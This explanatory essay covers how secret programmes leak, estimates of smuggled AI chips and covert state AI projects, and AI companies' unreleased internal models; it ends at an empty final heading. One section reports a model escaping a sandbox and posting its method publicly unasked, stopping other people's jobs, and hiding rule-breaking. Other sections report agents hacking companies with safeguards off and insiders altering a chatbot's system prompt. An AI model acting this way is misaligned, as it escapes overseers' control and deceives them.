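Reliable figures for staff and cost are hard to find for Iran. Fordow was a small plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to American talking points published by the Institute for Science and International Security, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about it. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and the United States and its allies went public within days. American officials said they would otherwise have revealed it early in any talks with Iran. They had therefore kept their knowledge of the plant secret for months to use in bargaining.

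| Programme | Rivals suspected | Rivals had proof | Someone acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | September 1941 | From late 1941, through Fuchs | Soviet Union tested its own bomb, August 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons | October 1979 | October 1989 | Private protest, May 1990; Russian ban, April 1992 |
| Natanz | About late 2001 | Site located by mid-2002; inspections then confirmed its purpose | Exiles went public, August 2002 |
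| Fordow | Several years before 2009 | Early 2009 | Public disclosure, September 2009 |

### A formula for how fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret of a given size should last. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. His formula for a group of constant size is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

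L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each person who knows it exposes it in a given year. The formula assumes that people act independently and that a single leak is enough to reveal the secret.

Grimes estimated p, the leak rate per person per year, from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gives a rate of 4.09 in a million. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. It involved 6,700 staff over 25 years, which gives 4.20 in a million. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which involved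 500 staff over six years and gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest rate to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

For 1,000 people at that rate, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,000, or about 0.0041. The chance of exposure within five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0041), or about 2%. The same calculation with 10,000 people, and with a leak rate a hundred times higher, gives very different answers:

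| People who know | Leak rate | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 5 years | Years until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Grimes's | 0.4% | 2% | 170 |
| 10,000 | Grimes's | 4% | 18% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 100 times higher | 29% | 81% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 times higher | 63% | 99% | 0.7 |

A secret shared by 1,000 people could last for generations or for a couple of years, depending on a number that Grimes took from three cases. The higher rate is plausible, since the FBI case alone implies a rate 60 times higher than the one he chose. He states in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", which is hard to reconcile with the first row. Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in one year, however many people know. For the last row, combining the individual chances directly gives 98%.

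Critics found an error within days. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when the number of conspirators falls over time, Grimes's curves show exposed secrets becoming secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change.

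The objections to his data are more serious. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) argues that the staff numbers are guesses, since perhaps only hundreds or even tens of NSA employees knew about PRISM. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) adds that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators, and that the Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals. Hagen also notes that an exposed plot has not necessarily failed, because many plots need to stay secret only until they succeed. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the rate reliable enough for a forecast.

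The estimate for the Soviet programme depends heavily on who is counted. With 65,000 people, Grimes's rate gives about a 2% chance of keeping the secret for the 17 years from the treaty to Pasechnik's defection. If the proportion with full clearance was the same everywhere as at Vector, only about 460 people knew everything, and counting only them raises the chance to 97%.

The Manhattan Project shows that most leaks don't expose a secret programme. Its 1,500 leaks, among 125,000 people over three years, come to about 0.4% per person per year, roughly a thousand times Grimes's rate. To expose a programme, a leak has to reach somebody who understands it, believes it and can act on it, and few people who heard a sermon about uranium would have understood its significance.

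### The secrets nobody knows about

The historical record contains only secrets that came out. Robbins and Hagen both point out that this selection bias also affects Grimes's leak rate. A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be.

Suppose there have been 100 secret programmes of similar size. Twenty were exposed after an average of ten years, and 80 are still secret after 30. A historian who knows only about the 20 would count 20 exposures in 200 programme-years, or one every ten. Including the hidden programmes adds 2,400 programme-years, so the true rate is one exposure every 130, and the historian would have overestimated the risk of exposure by a factor of 13.

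Grimes counts everyone on the payroll, which lowers his leak rate, but he also leaves out secrets that stayed secret, which raises it. Nobody knows which error is larger, so his rate isn't a true lower limit. Researchers can at least try to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected, but they have no comparable method for state secrets.

Programmes that were eventually exposed still show that a large workforce alone does not guarantee early discovery. Tens of thousands of people worked on illegal weapons for 17 years before rivals had proof.

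### What carries over to AI

The lessons about staff from the weapons programmes apply fairly directly to AI. Secrecy depends more on how many people know what a project is for than on how many work on it. Technicians can install chips without knowing which model will run on them, much as most employees at Vector weren't cleared to know the real purpose of the work there. Recruiting scientists is harder to hide. Flerov worked out that there was a bomb project from what physicists had stopped publishing, and an outsider might also notice if AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing. The clue would be weaker if they worked for companies that already publish little.

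Spending alone is a poor sign of a secret programme. The United States hid the Manhattan Project's $2 billion in its war budget, and Biopreparat was cheap compared with nuclear weapons. Purchases are a better sign, as they were at Natanz, and a hidden AI data centre would also have to buy chips that very few companies make.

Defectors would probably matter as much for AI as they did for germ weapons. Western governments had been suspicious for a decade because of satellite images and rumours, but Pasechnik could tell them what the institutes were for. A defecting AI researcher could bring internal test results, or even the model itself. The model would be excellent proof, but handing it over would also spread the technology, as Fuchs's spying did with the bomb.

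AI development differs from these programmes in the physical traces it leaves. Anthrax killed people downwind of the factory, and signs of the infection were still visible in autopsy slides 13 years later. Enrichment can leave uranium particles that inspectors collect with swabs. Training an AI model uses a great deal of electricity but leaves no comparable physical residue. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's network, the main evidence may be logs that the developer controls.

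Software is also faster to move and to develop. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet Union built a replacement anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, whereas a developer can copy a finished model to another site without building anything. Suspicions about the Soviet programme took ten years to prove, and those about Fordow took several. If proof took that long for an AI project with training runs of nine months or less, the project could produce several generations of models before a rival was sure that it existed.

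Governments might therefore have to act on suspicion, which has its own risks. In the 1980s the Reagan administration made accusations about Sverdlovsk and also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Wampler and Blanton note that investigators eventually found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated, and that this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax accusation, which was correct.

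## How large a hidden state AI project could be

A state that wants to build advanced AI in secret needs chips, and smuggling is the best evidence of how many it could get. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at that time, a third of China's, and roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had.

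### How analysts count smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain and then usually pass through a dealer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips separately at each of these two points, because the two estimates should roughly agree.

The export-side estimate starts with court cases and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is about 530,000.

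Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of those servers in China, although prosecutors say the front company had no capacity to store or use most of what it ordered. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces the ownership of an unnamed importer whose $4.6 billion of purchases match Megaspeed's, and identifies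 Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia as other routes.

The export-side estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips.

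The dealer-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and adds a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of about 700,000, with an even wider range because the uncertainty about the number of dealers multiplies the uncertainty about their sales.

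Epoch AI then averaged simulated results from both methods, giving more weight to the export side. Each method produces a few very large totals that pull the averages up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the dealer-side figure than the weights alone would make it.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. An earlier total of 452,000 started from a 2024 figure by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's dealer-side model also draws on CNAS's work. Some of the underlying evidence is what people in the trade told reporters. For example, CNAS (2025) cites a Chinese start-up founder who guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

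### What a hidden project might have

Chip smugglers have mostly had to get past exporters and customs officers. A state that had promised to limit its AI development would also have to hide its chips from foreign intelligence services and inspectors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes the most detailed attempt to estimate how many chips such a state could hide. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends a US-China agreement that it calls Plan A.

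In the scenario, the US and China make the deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies continue to develop AI there and publish their research, under a limit on capabilities that the two governments raise together. This delays superintelligence, AI better than humans at everything, until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation and assumes that the US government makes good decisions, but its portrayal of China, which cheats, is meant to be realistic.

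The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that this effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal begins, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well.

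Summaries of the plan give slightly different figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, states that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range. Rodriguez and Cox's summary for a podcast states that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. That is a different claim, because chips in small data centres are not necessarily hidden and a government could fail to declare a large one.

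In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table converts shares of that total into electricity and buildings, at about 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so actual power use would probably be lower.

| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Power | Sites needed to keep each under 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
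| 0.1% (low end of the range) | 200,000 | 260 megawatts | 3 |
| 0.25% (used in the scenario) | 500,000 | 650 megawatts | 7 |
| 0.75% (supplement's median) | 1.5 million | 1,950 megawatts | 20 |
| 1.4% (high end of the range) | 2.8 million | 3,640 megawatts | 37 |
| 3% (smuggled share in 2025) | 6 million | 7,800 megawatts | 79 |

Even 0.25% would be a lot of compute by today's standards. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario are nearly a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If each one did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a well-run training job, together they would pass California's threshold for a frontier model in about six days and could match the largest training run known in mid-2026 in about a month. A hidden project of this size could therefore build a model that would have been among the world's best quite recently. Whether it could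 then build something far more dangerous depends on how fast it could improve on that model.

### Why it might take a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to go through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The main reason is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a hidden project would have very little. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the process six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*).

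Suppose a leading company with 10 million H100-equivalents could get through an intelligence explosion in one year (both figures are invented). A hidden project with 500,000 would have a twentieth of the compute. If the same rule applies to larger cuts, the slowdown would be 6^(log₁₀ 20), or about 10. The hidden project would then need about ten years, or between five and fifteen across Larsen's range. If the company needed less than a year, the hidden project's time would shrink in proportion.

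Hardware would also wear out. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would have to replace its chips at least once, while both governments were watching the factories.

Better algorithms could shorten the schedule considerably. If a published discovery let a project get ten times as much work from each chip, the 500,000 chips in the example would do the work of 5 million. The slowdown would fall to 6^0.3, or about 1.7, and the ten years would become about 20 months. Open companies would learn of the discovery too, but the agreement might forbid them to use it. In *AI 2040*, researchers see a way to build AI that keeps learning on the job, and everyone realises that publishing it would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

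The plan aims to limit this risk by getting most of its progress from more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy, while slowing work on algorithms. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware. Critics in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted that regulators could do this. One argued that open research would probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another imagined regulators taking months to notice that a small published improvement had made everyone's models more dangerous. But a third estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely. The estimate of a decade depends on which of these views is right.

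Stolen models could help a hidden project even more. The scenario assumes that the countries in the agreement soon become confident they can prevent theft of model weights. If they can't, a hidden project could start with a model that took others years to develop. It could also train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation). Larsen lists both theft and distillation among the questions that need more work, and adds that team members had different intuitions about covert projects in general.

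How much a small hidden project matters depends partly on whether the agreement lets other AI development continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances altogether. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a defender of Plan A argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage while everyone else kept advancing, but might give it a large one if the rest of the world stopped for a decade. His opponent replied that a secret AI would still need robots, factories and weapons to be of military use, and that these would stand out in a world without much computing. Both points seem right, so a halt makes a hidden project more valuable to its owner but easier to notice once the owner tries to use it.

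### Does the smuggling record undercut the estimate?

China seems to have obtained about 3% of the world's compute through smuggling, more than twice the high end of the supplement's range. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is not necessarily a serious problem for the AI Futures Project.

Smuggled chips don't need to stay hidden once they have crossed the border. Dealers advertise them online, and customers can run them in ordinary data centres. The smuggling figure is therefore a much better measure of how many chips can get past export controls than of how many could run for years without a foreign intelligence service finding them. Under Plan A, China would have to move these chips to hidden sites or declare them.

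The total number of chips is also growing fast. By Epoch AI's median estimate, public allegations don't account for roughly 380,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. If all of these went into a secret project, they would be about 0.2% of the 200 million in the scenario, and even the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, would be only 0.8%. So the chips that China has already smuggled do not contradict the supplement.

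Future smuggling could push China's hidden compute above the supplement's range. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If it were still 3% of world supply in 2029, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents with poor records. The United States and its partners would have to find more than half of them to keep the hidden total within the supplement's range. The supplement's figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what could be hidden from a government that had become much better at enforcement. With 2025 levels of enforcement, the figure would probably be higher.

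### How investigators could find it

Satellites can spot the construction and cooling equipment of a large site, and thermal cameras can pick up its waste heat. A government that expects this can put its chips underground or inside a factory that already gives off heat. Analysts also have to know where to look, and even then they may not be able to tell what a site is for, as happened with Iran's Fordow enrichment plant.

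Electricity records could help narrow the search, because few warehouses need 90 megawatts. But the 650 megawatts in the scenario would be less than 0.1% of China's average electricity use, too little to stand out in national statistics. Investigators would need local records, which the Chinese government controls, and even those would miss a site with its own generator.

New training methods make it easier to use many small sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for training one model across several data centres with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. Small sites are harder to spot, but each additional site is another one that could be discovered. Suppose each of seven large sites has a 5% chance of discovery in a year. The chance that investigators find at least one is then about 30%. If the project splits its chips among 50 sites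 instead, the risk per site has to fall below about 0.7% before the project is any safer. It might well fall that far, but every extra site still needs guards, technicians and deliveries.

Chip records are probably the strongest tool, because they don't depend on finding a building. They exposed the gap at Megaspeed, and an agreement that gave both governments access to the manufacturers' sales records could reveal many more. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only those already under investigation. Records are weakest for chips that changed hands several times before anyone started checking. They also don't show what a chip is computing, only where it went. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses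 its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

China could also divert chips from its own factories, for which foreign governments have no sales records, but it currently makes too few for this to add much. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Without the smuggled memory, the same figures imply about 1%. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would run about 950,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have fewer than 70,000. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be about seven times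 the size of Horinger, which China built in the open, and would have to rely mostly on foreign chips, at least in the next few years.

Financial records can reveal front companies that buy much more equipment than they could use. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $9 billion, and black-market prices can be twice as high. Payments on that scale to foreign suppliers are hard to hide from every bank involved. But a government can easily hide the same sum in its own military budget, so financial records are mainly useful for detecting imports.

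Investigators could also watch the experts. Few people know how to train the best models, and if several of them left their jobs or stopped travelling, that would be a warning sign. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, so a scientist who stopped publishing would be more noticeable than today. A government careful to hide its project would leave its famous scientists in their jobs and use younger ones. It would also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

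Unlike satellites, inspectors can find out what chips are doing. A government might use chips in a declared data centre for forbidden training, so Plan A relies on monitoring equipment in every declared site. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But inspectors can enter an undeclared building only if the agreement lets them search on suspicion. They can also be fooled. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes smugglers who got past inspections by copying serial numbers.

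Finally, an insider could reveal what a building is for. Soviet experience suggests that a government can delay this for many years by telling few people the truth, and whistleblower laws do little to protect people from their own country's security service. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion guessed that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project under a very strict agreement. In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. Nobody has these today, so governments would have to manage the first years of an agreement without them.

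### The cost of a false alarm

A search good enough to find a few hidden sites will also flag many innocent ones. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 industrial sites, seven of which contain secret AI chips, using a method that flags 90% of the secret sites and 1% of the others. They would flag about six secret sites and 100 innocent ones, so a flagged site has only about a 6% chance of containing secret chips.

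If the analysts then checked the flagged sites against a second kind of evidence, such as chip records, and that check was as accurate as the first and independent of it, they would be left with about six correct alarms and one false one. In practice, the two checks would make some of the same errors. A secret military radar laboratory, for example, might use a lot of power, buy advanced chips through front companies and refuse visitors without training any AI models.

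False alarms are especially dangerous if governments plan to respond with force. Some propose that states deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Supporters argue that a rival's project endangers everyone else whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. They think a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence is already developing.

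Nuclear deterrence works partly because a government can usually tell when someone has attacked it and with what. Progress in AI is much harder to observe. A rival may be able to see a data centre but not whether the model inside is ordinary or about to transform military power. It therefore risks either waiting too long for certainty or starting a war over a harmless data centre. Threatening an attack is also least useful against a covert project, because an attacker can bomb only the sites it knows about. The United States and Britain made a similar mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that investigators later concluded it had abandoned years earlier.

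A right to inspect suspected sites would reduce this danger. The supplement estimates what China could hide without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might well have weaker evidence, such as satellite photographs, unusual purchases and rumours. Without an agreement, they could ignore these signs, complain or attack. An agreement would also let them ask to inspect the site, and a refusal would be much better evidence than the photographs.

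## What AI companies keep inside

An AI company can keep a model to itself without hiding any chips or buildings, unlike a state with a covert project. Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that the models behind the major chatbots each spend months inside the company before release. At the time, OpenAI had a model that could win a gold medal in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which the public would not get for months. In 2026, some of the models that companies held back could break into major operating systems or solve famous problems in mathematics.

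### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a well-documented case of a model used inside a company before it was announced, because Anthropic published the dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that a data leak revealed the model's existence in March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, so they could strengthen their defences.

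Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. On 9 June, it released a newer model in two forms, described in its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is open to everyone but passes high-risk requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of those blocks lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic told Nolan that it released Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. It also had commercial reasons, since it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

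OpenAI's clearest example is an internal model that it has used mainly to demonstrate mathematical ability. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, presents this model's proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, a question open for about 90 years. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents in parallel to find the proof, and that it described the model as more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had revealed in late August.

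In October OpenAI published 722 more papers by the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but had not released it by 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the state of both companies' internal models.

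| Model | Internal use | Announcement | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April, six weeks later | None; the newer Fable 5 came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 8 September 2026 at the latest | 8 September | None by 24 November, eleven weeks after the announcement |

These delays probably understate the gap, because by the time a model reaches the public, its developer may have a better one. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and her sources described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is vague, but OpenAI's mathematics papers support their account. So does a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years,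 which an Anthropic mathematician produced using an unreleased version of Claude.

A release can also leave out the abilities that matter most. When a user asks Fable 5 for help developing frontier AI, such as writing the software for a large training run, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may have weaker safeguards, but its own staff use Mythos 5 in their research. The restriction may well be sensible, but it leaves the public further behind in AI research, the ability most likely to widen the gap.

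Mathematicians were among the first outsiders to object. In September, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin reports that the group feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field. The group also asked the companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

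### What outsiders could not measure

A proof shows that a model is strong, but not how quickly a company's models are improving. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is one of the best indicators of that. A company can track this number for every model it trains, but outsiders can't calculate it without access to the model.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss, measured on its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

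Analysts outside OpenAI could count its chips, estimate its electricity use and test the models it sold, but none of that gave them this number. The acceleration had been going on for most of a year before OpenAI chose to publish. If loss falls seven times faster, a model three months ahead of public models is as far ahead, by this measure, as one 21 months ahead was before. Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the figures cover one company. Still, a regulator who assumed in the summer of 2026 that progress was continuing at the old pace would have been badly wrong about OpenAI.

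Companies are often secretive even about the models they release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

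A disclosure can contain very little information. OpenAI had stated that it trained two of its models on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and its own trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this statement a zero on how the company acquires its data. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable model. The index grades companies on their flagship products, so even a perfect score would provide no information about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

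### Theft and misuse by insiders

In a January 2025 essay, METR argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act against its developers while they are using it. Many safety policies concentrate on testing models before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but METR argued that the comparison fails because of these earlier risks. It wants AI developers to take precautions during development, as researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must do long before anyone makes a product from their work.

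Delaney and Acharya point out that a country trying to reach the frontier would need to steal a model before its release, because waiting would leave the country months behind. The cost of training also makes theft attractive, with the largest runs approaching $1 billion in 2025. Security was modest for something so valuable. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection, from one that stops hobbyists to one that could stop the world's best attackers, and Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. Carelessness is also a danger. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

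Insiders do not need to break in. The two best-known cases involve the standing instructions, or system prompt, of xAI's chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on the social network X. They discovered the instruction protecting Elon Musk and Donald Trump by reading the reasoning that the chatbot displayed. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, replied that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed the change.

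On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that somebody had bypassed the usual review of code changes and altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review process and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

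Both explanations come from xAI, and no outsider has confirmed them. Members of the public found both changes, but only because Grok was already public and behaved oddly in front of many people. An internal model has far fewer users, so colleagues or the company's own monitoring would have to catch a subtler change to its instructions, and in May 2025 xAI's controls failed to stop even a clumsy one. That makes the secret loyalties in some coup scenarios a little more plausible, though a line of text in a prompt is very different from a loyalty that survives testing.

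### Models that misbehave in internal use

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is the most detailed public evidence on METR's third danger. For the first time, the company held a model back for a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, because it was worried about the model's abilities. A team ran about a dozen quick checks, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and research leaders let internal use go ahead.

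The worst behaviour appeared afterwards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded and emailed the researcher, but it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one job on a shared server, and it stopped everyone else's similar jobs. In rare cases, it broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

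None of this was loss of control in the strict sense. In the escape test, the model never reached its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems, and the company is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks rather than following a hidden aim. Staff noticed the problems, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. But the company admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first used them. Its automated tests are poor at imitating long sessions on a networked computer, where the problems arose.

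METR had recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and Anthropic's review was a step in that direction. The review did not catch the worst behaviour, which is a reason to test for longer and under more realistic conditions. This failure also suggests that some dangers will show up only in real work, so monitoring after the review may matter more than the review itself.

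### Running without the public safeguards

A company's staff may also use a model with fewer protections than customers get. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, complained about this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that running them with "cyber safeguards off" might have contributed to some of the incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but he did not say which.

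The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies.

Both admissions concern tests of hacking ability, where there is a good reason to remove safeguards. Testers want to know what the model could do if somebody got round its protections, and they can't find out if it refuses to try. The test environment then has to contain whatever the model does, and in these cases it didn't. Chan's broader claim, that companies often use internal models without adequate safeguards, goes further than these admissions. The Mythos case is mixed evidence for that claim, since Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model but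 started that use after only a day of dedicated checks.

Chan also doubted that the safety tests companies publish reflect how they use their models. If a company tests the version it sells but its researchers use another, the published results may not cover the riskier version.

In a GovAI paper published the day before the briefing, Chan, the lead author, and the co-authors warn that AI could soon speed up its own development and consider what would happen if this led to an intelligence explosion. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. Unusually, they also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose companies, the two leaders in the field, are doing the work they warn about.

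Both men expect that work to move fast. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was a 60% or greater chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Pachocki has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen (2026), who adds that readers should treat such statements from commercial companies with some care. The statements may help attract investors and staff. As recently as June, Anthropic also judged Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers, which was evidence against imminent automation.

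If Clark and Pachocki are right, the most consequential use of AI will happen inside a few companies, on models that may never be sold. Delaney and Acharya expect the commercial incentive to keep models internal to grow as the models become more capable. Safety concerns are now another reason to do so. Mills reports that people inside both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and METR makes almost the same point.

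### The case for secrecy

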